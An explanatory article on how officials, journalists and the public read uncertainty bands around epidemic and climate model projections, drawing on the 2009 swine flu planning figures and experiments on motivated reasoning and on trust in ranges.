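# How policymakers and the press read uncertain model projections

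## What does an uncertainty band around a projection mean?

Governments rely on mathematical models to judge how an epidemic, an economy or the climate may develop. Because the inputs are uncertain, modellers usually publish a range of results, either as a shaded band around a line on a chart or as a low and a high figure. Officials, journalists and the public then have to interpret this range, which is often very wide in a crisis.

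In July 2009, less than three months after Britain's first cases of swine flu, England's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, gave reporters the figures the National Health Service was to use for planning. They combined two unknowns: the share of the population that would fall ill (5%, 10% or 30%) and the share of the ill who would die (0.1% or 0.35%). Walsh (2009), in a BBC post titled *Time for concern, not panic*, listed all six resulting death tolls, from 3,100 to 65,000, and warned that headline writers would pick the biggest. Headline writers did so, as in Laurance (2009), *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*. That article included Donaldson's warning that the figure was not a prediction. Further down, it gave a range that began at 19,000 because it covered only the highest of the three illness rates.

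*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the British response, found that the ministers' crisis committee had heard as early as 27 April that modelling would be weak because data were lacking. The committee kept asking for forecasts anyway, and the uncertainty at times frustrated ministers and officials. Donaldson took great care in his briefings, and a number of journalists reported the figures responsibly, but the impression still spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. There had been 457 known deaths by 18 March 2010.

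Whether it is fair to judge the model by comparing 457 with 65,000 depends on what kind of statement the 65,000 figure was, and nobody had offered it as a prediction.

### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast states what modellers expect to happen, and readers can later check it against events. A projection describes what would follow if stated assumptions held. A scenario is one internally consistent set of assumptions and the path that follows from it, usually without a probability.

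*Scenario design for infectious disease projections* describes forecasts as unconditional predictions and scenario projections as conditional ones, for which modellers typically give the probability of each outcome if the scenario's assumptions hold, but not the probability of the assumptions themselves. A 95% band around a scenario projection therefore applies only if those assumptions hold. Readers cannot get the overall chance of, say, full hospitals next February from that band alone.

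*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* explains that human behaviour and new variants become highly uncertain beyond a short horizon. Forecasters therefore tend to forecast only a short way ahead, while scenario modellers project further by assuming values for what they cannot foresee.

Even specialists do not all use the word "projection" in the same way. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London reserves "projection" for an extrapolation that assumes present conditions continue, and uses "scenario" when the conditions change. He noted that people often call all of these "forecasts".

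The 65,000 figure was a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible planning assumption that the UK government uses to decide what to prepare for. Hine thought the name was misleading because planners had set each parameter at its own reasonable worst, which made the combination much less likely than any of its parts. Suppose there was a one in ten chance that illness would spread that widely, a one in ten chance that it would kill that often, and the two were independent. The chance of both would be one in a hundred, which is lower than most people would expect from the word "reasonable".

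### Percentiles, bands and coverage

Modellers produce most bands on epidemic charts by running a model many times, varying the uncertain inputs and the random events. Each run produces a trajectory, a path over time. For each week, they sort the values from all the runs and read off percentiles. A quarter of the runs fall below the 25th percentile, and half fall below the 50th, which is the median.

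A central 50% band goes from the 25th percentile to the 75th. A 95% band goes from the 2.5th to the 97.5th, so one run in forty lies above it and one in forty below. The central estimate is the line in the middle, usually the median or the most likely value. Central banks' fan charts use bands similarly.

The same set of model runs can look precise or vague depending on which band the modeller prints. If projected bed numbers follow a bell curve around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300, the 50% band is roughly 800 to 1,200 and the 95% band is roughly 400 to 1,600. A reader who misses the label may conclude that the wider band comes from a worse model. Readers may also think a model has failed when the outcome falls outside the 50% band, although this should happen half the time.

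Coverage is the share of later outcomes that fall inside the bands. Good 90% bands have coverage near 90%. Coverage of 60% means the bands were too narrow. Coverage of 100% over a long record is also a fault, because anyone can achieve it by drawing bands from zero to the whole population. A single miss is little evidence that the bands are poor. Misses in twenty consecutive weeks are weaker evidence than twenty separate failures, because one misjudged wave can cause them all.

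Scoring a projection this way makes sense only while its assumptions hold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which gathered six-month projections from several modelling teams, provides a large test. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, the preprint of the Hub's evaluation, reports that coverage was near its target for the most plausible scenarios in the periods before a new variant appeared.

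### Where the width comes from

*Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* (Zelner, Riou and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of uncertainty. One is chance. Early in an outbreak, a single person who infects dozens of others can change its course, so two outbreaks of the same virus can lead to very different epidemics even when it is equally contagious in both.

Another source of uncertainty is the model's parameters, the fixed numbers that go into it, such as the average time between infection and symptoms. Early case counts aren't enough to determine all the parameters at once, because a fast-spreading virus that arrived recently can produce the same counts as a slower one that arrived earlier. Modellers therefore have to use outside estimates for some of them, and if they treat those estimates as more certain than they are, the projection will also look more certain than it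 is.

The third is the choice of model. In the first weeks in Wuhan, some teams used reported cases directly, which assumes that doctors were detecting a constant share of infections. Others let that share change over time. Still others ignored the Wuhan counts and used cases among travellers elsewhere. All three choices are defensible, but they can give different estimates of how contagious the virus was.

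People also change their behaviour as an epidemic grows, and Zelner and colleagues consider it implausible to assume otherwise beyond the first few weeks. If an alarming projection persuades people to stay at home, the projected wave may never come, and the modellers may look foolish even though the projection was sound on its own assumptions.

Research can reduce some of these sources of uncertainty but not others. Better data can give a more precise estimate of an incubation period, but no amount of data can show whom a particular traveller will sit next to. Although the 2009 swine flu range was wide, it accounted only for uncertainty about two parameters.

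### Why more data can widen the range

The uncertainty band around an epidemic projection can widen even as evidence comes in. The reason is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. According to Thompson, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2020), in *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies*, an outbreak will eventually fade out if R is below one and stays there. If R stays above one, infections multiply with every round of transmission until immunity or a change in behaviour lowers R.

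If 1,000 people are newly infected and R is estimated to be between 0.9 and 1.1, then after ten rounds of transmission the low value gives about 350 new infections per round and the high value about 2,600. After twenty rounds the figures are about 120 and 6,700. An estimate of 2.8 to 3.2 would be less exact, but every value in that range would mean the epidemic was growing. So when a lockdown brings R down towards one, modellers may be less sure whether infections will rise or fall, even if new data has improved their estimate of R.

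*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) models the epidemic in Spain by adding a confined group to the standard model, which divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. If susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, the reproduction number eventually falls from its initial value, R₀, to R₀ × p/(p + q), as long as most of the population remains uninfected. The epidemic comes under control only if that product is below one. The curve of infections flattens in either case, so flattening doesn't prove that the lockdown is strong enough.

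Castro and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020. The lower edge of its 95% band flattened, while the upper edge kept growing exponentially. Confinement controlled the epidemic in only 26% of the fits. Active cases peaked around 18 April, but this is not evidence against the 26% figure, because the government had changed the conditions by closing all non-essential businesses on 30 March. The researchers then generated complete, error-free data from their own equations and fitted the model to those data. The projected paths still spread apart, and with both the real and the artificial data, adding observations did not always narrow the band.

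Their model is deliberately simple. They expect more elaborate models of the same family to behave similarly, because exponential growth drives those too. This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't test those models. Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread* quoted another researcher, Bhatt, who said this unpredictability was not a new finding but saw value in drawing attention to it. Ministers face a practical difficulty, which an invited discussion for the Royal Statistical Society put as a question: should a 51% probability that R is above one be enough to make a policy decision?

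### What the band leaves out

A band reflects only the uncertainty in the parts of a model that modellers allowed to vary. If they fix a parameter at one value, it adds nothing to the band's width, however poorly that value is known. The same is true of the model's structure. The simplest epidemic models assume that everyone mixes equally with everyone else, and *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (Silva, Del Valle and Plank, 2025) notes that this often leads them to overestimate transmission. Running such a model ten thousand times makes the edges of the band smoother but doesn't correct the error, because every run makes the same assumption.

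In *How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?*, Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues (2022) audited 496 papers from seven fields, including climate science, health science and political science. They looked for uncertainty from the data, the model's parameters and the model's structure, and found that no field dealt with all three consistently. Some omissions were harmless, because a source did not apply or was impractical to quantify, but others were not. In 2019 a German study reported steep declines in insects, which the press called an "insect Armageddon". When other researchers allowed for uncertainty in the model's structure, only one of the five reported declines remained clear.

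Assumptions about the future can fail too, and no band around a scenario's projection accounts for that. The Hub's projections ran six months ahead. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* reports that the assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks before changed circumstances, such as a more contagious variant, made them wrong.

A narrow band may reflect less of the real uncertainty than a wide one. For example, one team projecting demand for hospital beds might use a single model, assume that a fixed share of infections lead to hospital, and publish a range of 900 to 1,100. Another might try three models, let the share vary, and publish 500 to 2,000. The first team looks more expert, but its range may be narrower only because it held constant the things it did not know. A wide range doesn't prove that a team is honest either, since a team can make its range very wide to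 avoid being wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a record of how often the team's past ranges contained the actual outcome, and in the first weeks of a crisis there usually isn't one.

### A band that misses every peak

Even a band that leaves nothing out can mislead because of how modellers summarise the runs. Suppose a model produces twenty runs of hospital demand over twenty weeks. In each run, demand is 100 beds except for one week, when it jumps to 1,000, and that week is different in every run.

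| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | … | Week 20 | Peak of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | … | 100 | 1,000 |
| Run 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | … | 100 | 1,000 |
| Run 3 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | … | 100 | 1,000 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Run 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | … | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Median of the 20 runs | 100 | 100 | 100 | … | 100 | 1,000 |
| Central 80% band | 100–100 | 100–100 | 100–100 | … | 100–100 | 1,000–1,000 |

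In any given week, 19 of the 20 runs are at 100. The median is therefore 100, as are the 10th and 90th percentiles, which mark the edges of the central 80% band. The chart shows a flat line with no visible uncertainty. But every run reaches 1,000 at some point, so a hospital that provides 300 beds based on the chart will run out in all 20 runs.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the number of beds the hospital will need in week 7, and the manager needs to know how many it will need at the worst moment. Calculating that requires finding the peak of each run first and then taking percentiles of those peaks, as in the last column. The distortion arises because the runs peak in different weeks. If they all peaked in the same week, the median for that week would be 1,000. The date of the peak is one of the things Castro and colleagues found so hard to predict.

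Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that the standard summary of epidemic runs, a band calculated separately for each point in time, can understate the peaks. In their invented town of Transmithaca, the week-by-week band suggests a peak between 2,000 and 3,000, but every run goes above 4,000. In sets of simulated curves for Denmark, 67%, 54% and 38% of the peaks lay above the 75th percentile line. A reader who assumed that three-quarters of the peaks would stay below that line would have expected 25%. Displays that show whole trajectories can avoid the problem, but the shaded band was the standard approach when COVID-19 arrived.

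### What readers do with a band

Even an attentive reader acting in good faith can therefore misunderstand a band. Many readers are less attentive, and often they focus on only one part of it. Walsh admitted that journalists given a range tend "to go for the extremes". Others focus on the central estimate and forget the width. This leads to variance neglect, in which readers weight precise and imprecise results more equally than the difference in their precision justifies.

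A minister who opposes restrictions cherry-picks the bottom of the range, or the model with the mildest outcome, while one who favours them picks the top. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for interpreting evidence to support a conclusion one already wants, which people can do without noticing.

Dismissal means rejecting the model altogether because its range seems too wide to be useful or because one of its figures did not come true. Anyone who remembers only the 65,000 and the 457 has a ready excuse to ignore the next projection.

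These reactions can be hard to tell apart. An editor may print 65,000 to catch readers' attention with a large number or to embarrass the government, and the headline will be the same. Distinguishing them requires knowing what readers believed before they saw the range, then checking whether people with opposite views pick opposite ends.

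## Do readers pick the part of a range that suits them?

To tell whether people pick the end of a range that suits them, researchers need to know how people read a range when they have no stake in it. A bare range such as "400 to 1,600 beds" doesn't show which values are more likely, so readers have to guess, and different guesses can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a hospital can provide 1,300 beds and a model projects demand of 400 to 1,600. Readers can understand both ends of the range correctly and still disagree about the chance that demand will exceed 1,300. If the range is the 95% band of a bell curve centred on 1,000, the chance is about 16%. A reader who thinks every value in the range is equally likely will put it at 25%. A reader who expects either a very mild or a very severe outcome, with half the probability in the lowest quarter of the range and half in the highest, will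 put it at 50%.

### What people imagine inside a bare range

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people picture the values inside a numerical range and found that people differ a great deal. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) reviewed this and similar research for the European Food Safety Authority in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. They report that most people saw either all values as equally likely or the middle as more likely, and that the two groups were similar in size. A small minority (11%, 8.3% and 12.1% for the three risks in the study) thought the ends were more likely than the middle. The pattern was similar whether the range described a probability or an outcome.

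When Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory added a best estimate and a confidence level to a range, fewer people thought all values were equally likely or that the ends were more likely than the middle. A picture of a bell curve also led more people to favour the middle. In one experiment, participants could reject all the shapes offered, and those who did said they didn't trust the data or the forecaster.

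People who are good with numbers don't all read ranges in the same way either. In the 2015 studies, they were particularly likely to favour the middle. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that highly numerate participants were more prone to treat all the values in a range as about equally likely, even though their estimates were more accurate overall.

Treating all values in a range as equally likely is sometimes reasonable. Most bands from epidemic models have more runs near the middle than at the edges, but the British swine flu range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths came from six combinations of assumptions, and nobody had attached probabilities to them. A reader who imagined a bell curve peaking near 34,000 would have assumed something the planners never said.

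Officials and journalists also often give only one end of a range, as in "up to 65,000 deaths" or "more than a 30% chance". Hart and colleagues describe experiments in which Hohle and Teigen gave people climate-related forecasts like these. Most people guessed a value close to the stated limit, even when the wording allowed a very wide range. For example, people tended to take "over 30%" to mean a figure not far above 30%, although it allows anything up to 100%. If "up to" works the same way, many readers who see only the top of a range in a headline will expect a value near it. Hart and colleagues found no study that tested whether giving the full range would change this.

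### The pull of the worst case

In 1995 Johnson and Slovic asked a convenience sample of Americans to imagine that their drinking water contained a chemical that could cause cancer. The scenario gave the most likely risk as 1 in a million, with a possible range of zero to 10 in a million. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) report in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that about half the respondents thought the highest figure was correct.

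Other studies found a weaker effect. Hart and colleagues report that 22% of participants in another study by Johnson and Slovic focused on the highest value. When Viscusi and colleagues presented a range, 20% of their sample chose an extreme value, and the researchers concluded that a fair number of people are swayed by either the most adverse or the most favourable information. In *Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (1997), Viscusi found that people who received two conflicting estimates of the same risk gave more weight to the higher one. The share of people drawn to an extreme varies from about one in ten to one in two. Differences in question wording and topic probably explain some of this variation, so no single figure from these experiments can be applied to newspaper readers in a pandemic.

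Han and colleagues, whose work van der Bles and colleagues summarise, held focus groups on cancer risk with 48 American adults. Most found "somewhere between 5% and 13%" more worrying than a single figure of 9%, the midpoint of that range. In follow-up experiments, a range given in words raised worry, but a range shown on a bar chart lowered it. Optimistic people reported less worry after seeing a range than after seeing a single figure. This suggests that temperament affects which end of a range people dwell on, even when the subject isn't political.

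The worst case is sometimes the lowest number in a range. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* describes an experiment about bequests of artworks, some of which might be fakes. In one version, the range for the number of genuine works started at 10 and had its midpoint at 14. Many participants guessed 14, but a good many others guessed 10 or 12, leaning towards the lower, more disappointing end.

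Readers of climate projections seem to estimate below the mean forecast, whereas the drinking-water study alone would suggest estimates above it. In an experiment in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, participants read forecasts from two experts and then gave their own best estimates. These averaged 2.2 below the mean of the experts' forecasts when the experts were imprecise and 3.7 below it when they contradicted each other. For scale, the participants' own ranges ran from roughly 13 to 31.

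A reader who suspects that an agency plays down risks may have good reason to think the truth is near the alarming end of its range. Johnson and Slovic found some sign of this suspicion. When they gave zero as the lowest possible risk, people tended to agree that the government could be wrong and that the true risk was higher. People worried slightly less when the lowest value was 1 in 10 million, although that is higher than zero.

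Other people focus on one end of a range because they misunderstand the display. Savelli and Joslyn showed people temperature ranges on a graphic with a separate key for the probability, and many of them focused on one end. The researchers thought these readers had mistaken the two numbers for the night's low and the day's high. The tendency was much weaker when the range and its probability appeared together in a sentence. Researchers can't tell from the results whether a reader made this mistake, was frightened or wanted to support a particular view.

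### Opposite views, opposite ends

A shared pull towards the worst case would move everyone in the same direction, whereas motivated reasoning should move people with opposite views in opposite directions. Dieckmann and three colleagues tested for motivated reasoning in two studies in 2017. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the forecasts they used, in which a law letting citizens carry concealed guns would reduce the number of sexual assaults by between 500 and 9,000. Participants chose the picture that matched their view of the range. The pictures showed all values as equally likely, or the middle, low or high values as more likely.

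People who favoured gun rights tended to choose a picture in which the middle or high values were more likely, which would mean that the law prevented more assaults. Those less in favour typically chose the one in which low values were more likely. Van der Bles and colleagues report that beliefs about global warming had a similar effect on how people read a range on that subject. The difference between the camps remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so weaker maths skills on one side can't fully explain it.

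In the follow-up study, some participants also saw a bell curve showing that values in the middle of the range were more likely than those at the ends. People who saw only the range still leaned toward the part that suited them, but those who also saw the curve did so much less. Hart and colleagues note that the researchers in one instance described this tendency as "eliminated". They conclude that people read a range in a motivated way only when the message allows it.

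This study is the most direct evidence that readers pick the part of a range that suits them, because it used ranges and compared people with opposing views. However, the bell curve experiment is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers showed people a picture and then asked them to choose among pictures, so some may have recognised the right answer without changing their minds about what the gun law would do.

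Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2017), in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, studied how people respond when a new range replaces an old figure. They sorted about 300 Americans by how strongly they believed in man-made climate change and told them that scientists expected the United States to warm by at least 6°F by 2100. After the participants had given their own estimates, half read that scientists now expected 1 to 5°F, and the other half read 7 to 11°F. Weak believers lowered their estimates after reading the lower range but hardly changed them after reading the higher one. Strong believers adjusted their estimates in response to either range, but more after the higher one. People in between responded about equally to both.

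Each group gave more weight to the news that fitted what it already thought. Either a wish to have been right all along or ordinary caution about surprising claims would explain this. Wishful thinking about the climate can't, because the strong believers moved most towards an outcome that nobody wants.

### Do the findings replicate?

Most of the attempts to replicate motivated reasoning with numbers use a different task from Dieckmann's. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave people a table of invented results and asked what the study showed. In one version, the study was about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns made crime rise or fall:

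| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. A hasty reader notices that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and only 107 without one, and concludes that bans increase crime. The correct method is to compare the share of cities in each group where crime rose, which favours the ban. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial, and some versions had the column labels swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

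People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, answers were less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the most numerate people worked through the figures only when the easy answer was unwelcome, which they called "motivated numeracy". If this effect is real, teaching people to read uncertainty bands could make political arguments about them worse.

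The finding that political differences grow with numeracy has not held up well. Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, repeated the experiment with 3,000 people, and found no general tendency of this kind (*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, 2021). The simpler finding, that people answer more accurately when the correct answer agrees with their politics, has held up better. Gustafsson and colleagues found it again in their own work, and they count Persson's study among several that support it.

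*Motivated reasoning about climate change* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel, 2024) measured how far each person's reading of evidence leaned towards their own views. British participants read two invented studies, one in which stricter rules reduced carbon dioxide emissions and one in which the rules increased them. The results were mirror images, so an unbiased reader's answers should have been too. Supporters of strict rules leaned towards reading the results as favourable to the rules, and opponents leaned the other way, but the effect was small. The correlation between attitude and lean was 0.09 among 556 people and 0.11 among 1,198, so attitudes accounted for about 1% of the differences in lean between people.

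For the second of these experiments, the researchers changed the wording to stress that the rules restricted personal freedom, hoping for a stronger effect, but this made little difference. An earlier study with the same design, on COVID-19 mask mandates, had found a correlation of 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the differences. Attitudes may therefore have a much larger influence on a subject that is dividing people at the time. Numerate participants were better at noticing that the two studies they were shown reached opposite results, but they were no less influenced by their attitudes than other participants were.

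Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 American adults with the gun and skin cream problems. Some saw the usual table, and others saw a coloured line for each group, divided to show the share of good and bad results. 56% answered correctly with the lines and 43% with the table. The abstract reports this as "75 percent greater accuracy", but that is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30%. The lines helped just as much with skin cream as with guns, so they made the problem easier but did not specifically reduce any political lean.

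Yu and Opfer did not find motivated numeracy when they grouped participants by party and ideology. In an unplanned analysis, they grouped participants by their earlier opinions about the effect of gun control or a skin cream, and found a version of motivated numeracy. More numerate people did better when the data supported their earlier opinion, but not when the data contradicted it. This pattern appeared for the skin cream too. Participants knew nothing about the cream, but 57% had said in advance that it would probably make rashes worse.

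Participants as a whole, however, showed no general tendency to favour conclusions they agreed with. On the gun problem, they were right 50% of the time when the data agreed with their views and 52% when the data contradicted them. On the skin cream problem, the figures were 37% and 61%. When accuracy is this close to guessing, small differences in the errors people make can create or hide a bias, which is a weakness of all experiments of this kind.

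Gustafsson and colleagues asked British participants whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms had increased or reduced support for extremism in German towns. They compared high and low scorers on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which combines obedience to authority, conservatism and traditional values. On their first attempt, low scorers were right 70.5% of the time when support had fallen and 52.3% when it had risen. High scorers were right 30.6% of the time when it had fallen and 53.7% when it had risen, but the difference between those two figures fell just short of statistical significance.

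The researchers then showed everyone the same problem again with an explanation of how to work out the percentages. Accuracy improved, but the lean shrank only slightly. They think many people didn't bother to read the explanation. In their second experiment, they printed the percentages in the table itself, and the lean shrank substantially. Baker and colleagues had earlier tried to make the task easier by choosing numbers with a more obvious difference. That also reduced the lean only slightly, perhaps because people still had to work out the proportions.

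These figures warrant caution. Over both attempts in the first experiment, high scorers on the authoritarianism scale were right 68% of the time when the skin cream had worked and 36% when it had made the rash worse. No political motive explains a gap that large on a question about skin cream, which suggests that some of the differences in such experiments come from chance or from how people tackle the table.

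### Motive or sensible discounting?

People who read the same range differently may not be making a mistake, since it is reasonable to combine a new forecast with whatever else they know, or believe they know, about the subject.

Suppose Anna and Ben both read the forecast that a gun law would prevent between 500 and 9,000 assaults, a range with a midpoint of 4,750. From earlier reading, Anna thinks a figure below the midpoint is three times as likely as one above it, and Ben thinks the reverse. The forecast doesn't indicate which values in the range are more likely, so it gives neither of them a reason to change those odds. If they treat all values within each half of the range as equally likely, Anna's average guess will be about 3,700 and Ben's about 5,800. Their guesses fall on opposite sides of the midpoint even though both have followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining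 earlier beliefs with new evidence.

Now suppose the forecast includes a bell curve, with 500 and 9,000 as the limits of its 95% band. The same calculation then gives guesses of about 3,900 and 5,600, which are closer together because the new evidence is more specific. Dieckmann and colleagues found this pattern in 2017, when readers leaned in opposite directions with a bare range and leaned less with a graphic. The result therefore shows that prior views shape how people read a range, but not that people were deceiving themselves. The same is true of the climate study by Sunstein and colleagues, because anyone with good reason to expect severe warming also has good reason to doubt a sudden report that it will be mild.

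The experiments with tables are harder to explain this way. Participants had to say what an invented study showed, which meant comparing percentages such as 75% and 84%. Someone whose prior knowledge about guns made them think the study was wrong could still report its result correctly.

Another possible explanation is effort rather than motive. The calculation is difficult and the participants had little reason to get it right, so many of them may have skipped it and answered from general knowledge. Gustafsson and colleagues favour this account. It fits the improvement when they printed the percentages. It also fits Yu and Opfer's finding that earlier opinions mattered even for skin cream, a subject that few people could connect to their political identity. On this view, people rely less on their earlier opinions when the evidence is easier to use.

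Researchers can design an experiment in which sensible discounting would have no effect. They ask each participant for a figure, such as a crime rate, that the participant thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. The participant then receives a message saying that the true answer is higher, or that it is lower, and judges whether the message comes from a truthful source or a false one. By the participant's own estimate, a truthful source and a false one were each 50% likely to say "higher", so the message contains no evidence about the source's honesty. Anyone who follows Bayes' rule should trust "higher" and "lower" equally, whatever their politics.

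People tested in this way nevertheless tend to trust the message that suits their politics, on subjects including climate change, immigration, crime and gun laws. This is stronger evidence of a real motive than any of the studies with ranges or tables, although the participants were judging a source, not choosing a value within a projection. Together, the experiments make it likely that some people favour the part of a range they would like to be true. But they don't show that this is the main reason readers disagree about a range, and the effect may be small on less heated subjects.

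### From private judgement to public use

Nearly all of this research measures what people privately think or how they answer survey questions. Most participants were members of the public, often recruited online, and their answers had no consequences. Hutmacher and colleagues paid participants £1.05 for about six minutes' work. Hart and colleagues point out that much of the research relies on convenience samples and call for studies with decision-makers, who may reach different conclusions. The results may not show how officials change their minds when they see a range, because officials have advisers, responsibilities and more time.

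The experiments also can't show which figure a person would quote in public. A health minister may privately expect the middle of a range, and so appear unbiased in a survey, but still cite the top to persuade people to stay at home or to avoid blame if the worst happens. Hart and colleagues list such strategic choices as one reason why people focus on the ends of ranges, alongside unclear communication and distrust of the scientists. Someone who believes the low end may also quote the central estimate because colleagues would challenge anything else. Evidence of selective quotation has to come from comparing what governments and newspapers said about a projection with the full range they had.

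## Does a wide range make people trust a forecast less?

Many scientists and officials fear that a wide range will make the public dismiss a projection altogether. Most experiments on this fear test the effect of mentioning uncertainty at all, and far fewer test the effect of widening the range.

### A narrow range that is wrong

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an experiment in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. One estimate was 140 to 150 and the other was 50 to 300. The researchers told them the correct answer was 159. Only the wide range contained it, but 90% of them thought the narrow one was better.

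Yaniv and Foster had already proposed an explanation in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. People want an estimate to be both accurate and informative, but these aims conflict. A forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% is very likely to be right, but it is little help to someone choosing a mortgage.

Their model gives each estimate a score, with lower scores being better:

score = |t − m| / g + a penalty that grows with g

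Here t is the true answer, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. The narrow UN estimate has its middle at 145 and misses by 14, which divided by its width of 10 gives 1.4. The wide estimate has its middle at 175 and misses by 16, which divided by its width of 250 gives only 0.06. The wide range does much better on this measure, so people's dislike of it must come from the penalty for width.

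If the penalty is half the natural logarithm of the width, the narrow range scores about 2.6 and the wide one about 2.8. Lower scores are better, so the narrow range does better. If the penalty is only 0.3 times the logarithm, the scores are about 2.1 and 1.7, and the wide range does better. The size of the penalty represents how much a listener wants a definite answer.

The 90% who preferred the narrow range chose reasonably, because its middle was slightly closer to the truth and so gave a better single guess. But an organiser who ordered 150 flags, the top of that range, would have been nine short.

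Listeners can see at once how informative a forecast is, but they have to wait to find out whether it was accurate. Yaniv and Foster suggest that this delay encourages forecasters to be too precise. They asked 43 people to answer general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 95% sure contained the truth, but only 43% of the ranges did. The typical participant would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

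*Climate Scientists' Wide Prediction Intervals May Be More Likely but Are Perceived to Be Less Certain* (Løhre et al., 2019) reports six experiments on climate forecasts in which people more often associated wide ranges with uncertainty than with certainty, although the wording of the question affected their answers. Yet anyone who is 60% sure that the sea will rise by 50 to 70 centimetres must be at least 60% sure that it will rise by 30 to 90. A panel of scientists that widens a range so that it can call the forecast "very likely" may therefore sound less certain.

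This evidence doesn't prove that people distrust wide ranges. Participants in the UN experiment had to choose between two estimates, and they might have trusted the one they rejected well enough if they had seen it alone.

### Adding a range to a single figure

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field test on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read the estimate without a range, but was told that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global warming.

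The table shows how much the average rating of trust in the number differed from the average for a text that mentioned no uncertainty. That text averaged 4.52 in the first experiment.

| Experiment | Subject | With a range and a central estimate | With a verbal statement of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK unemployment, tigers in India, global warming since 1880 | −0.21, not significant | −1.01 |
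| 2 | UK unemployment, with ranges of different widths | No significant fall | Significant fall |
| 3 | A fall in UK unemployment, written as a news article | −0.10, not significant | About −0.5 |
| 4 | Migration from the EU to the UK, written as a news article | No significant fall | −0.62 |
| BBC News | UK unemployment rate | No significant change | No significant change (only the word "estimated") |

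Across the four online experiments combined, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced it by 0.55. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 54% chance that a randomly chosen reader who saw no uncertainty would report more trust than one who saw a range. The chance is about 65% for a verbal statement, and it would be 50% if there were no effect. Trust in the people who produced the numbers fell by 0.21 standard deviations with a verbal statement and hardly changed with a range.

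Vague statements of uncertainty may reduce trust more than a range does, because they admit ignorance without saying how much. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range shows some precision, so readers are less likely to see the admission as incompetence. But single words such as "estimated" or "around" did not affect trust, and readers didn't seem to notice them.

The way a range was presented also affected trust, though not reliably. In the third experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly reduced trust, but "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)", which gives the same limits, did not. In the fourth experiment, the plus-or-minus format had no significant effect. Giving the range without a central estimate also reduced trust in the third experiment, which may matter for planning figures such as the swine flu death tolls, which had no central estimate.

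In the BBC test on 15 October 2019, some readers of a real article saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who had seen the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain. They trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much as other readers did. However, the respondents had chosen to answer, and they already gave the statisticians more than five out of seven for trustworthiness.

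All five tests concerned numbers about the past or present. A projection of deaths or sea levels also depends on events that haven't happened yet. Daoust and Bastien (2021) came closer to that case by testing graphs of projected COVID-19 deaths. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns report in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* that adding confidence intervals to these graphs changed neither trust in the statistics nor support for public health measures.

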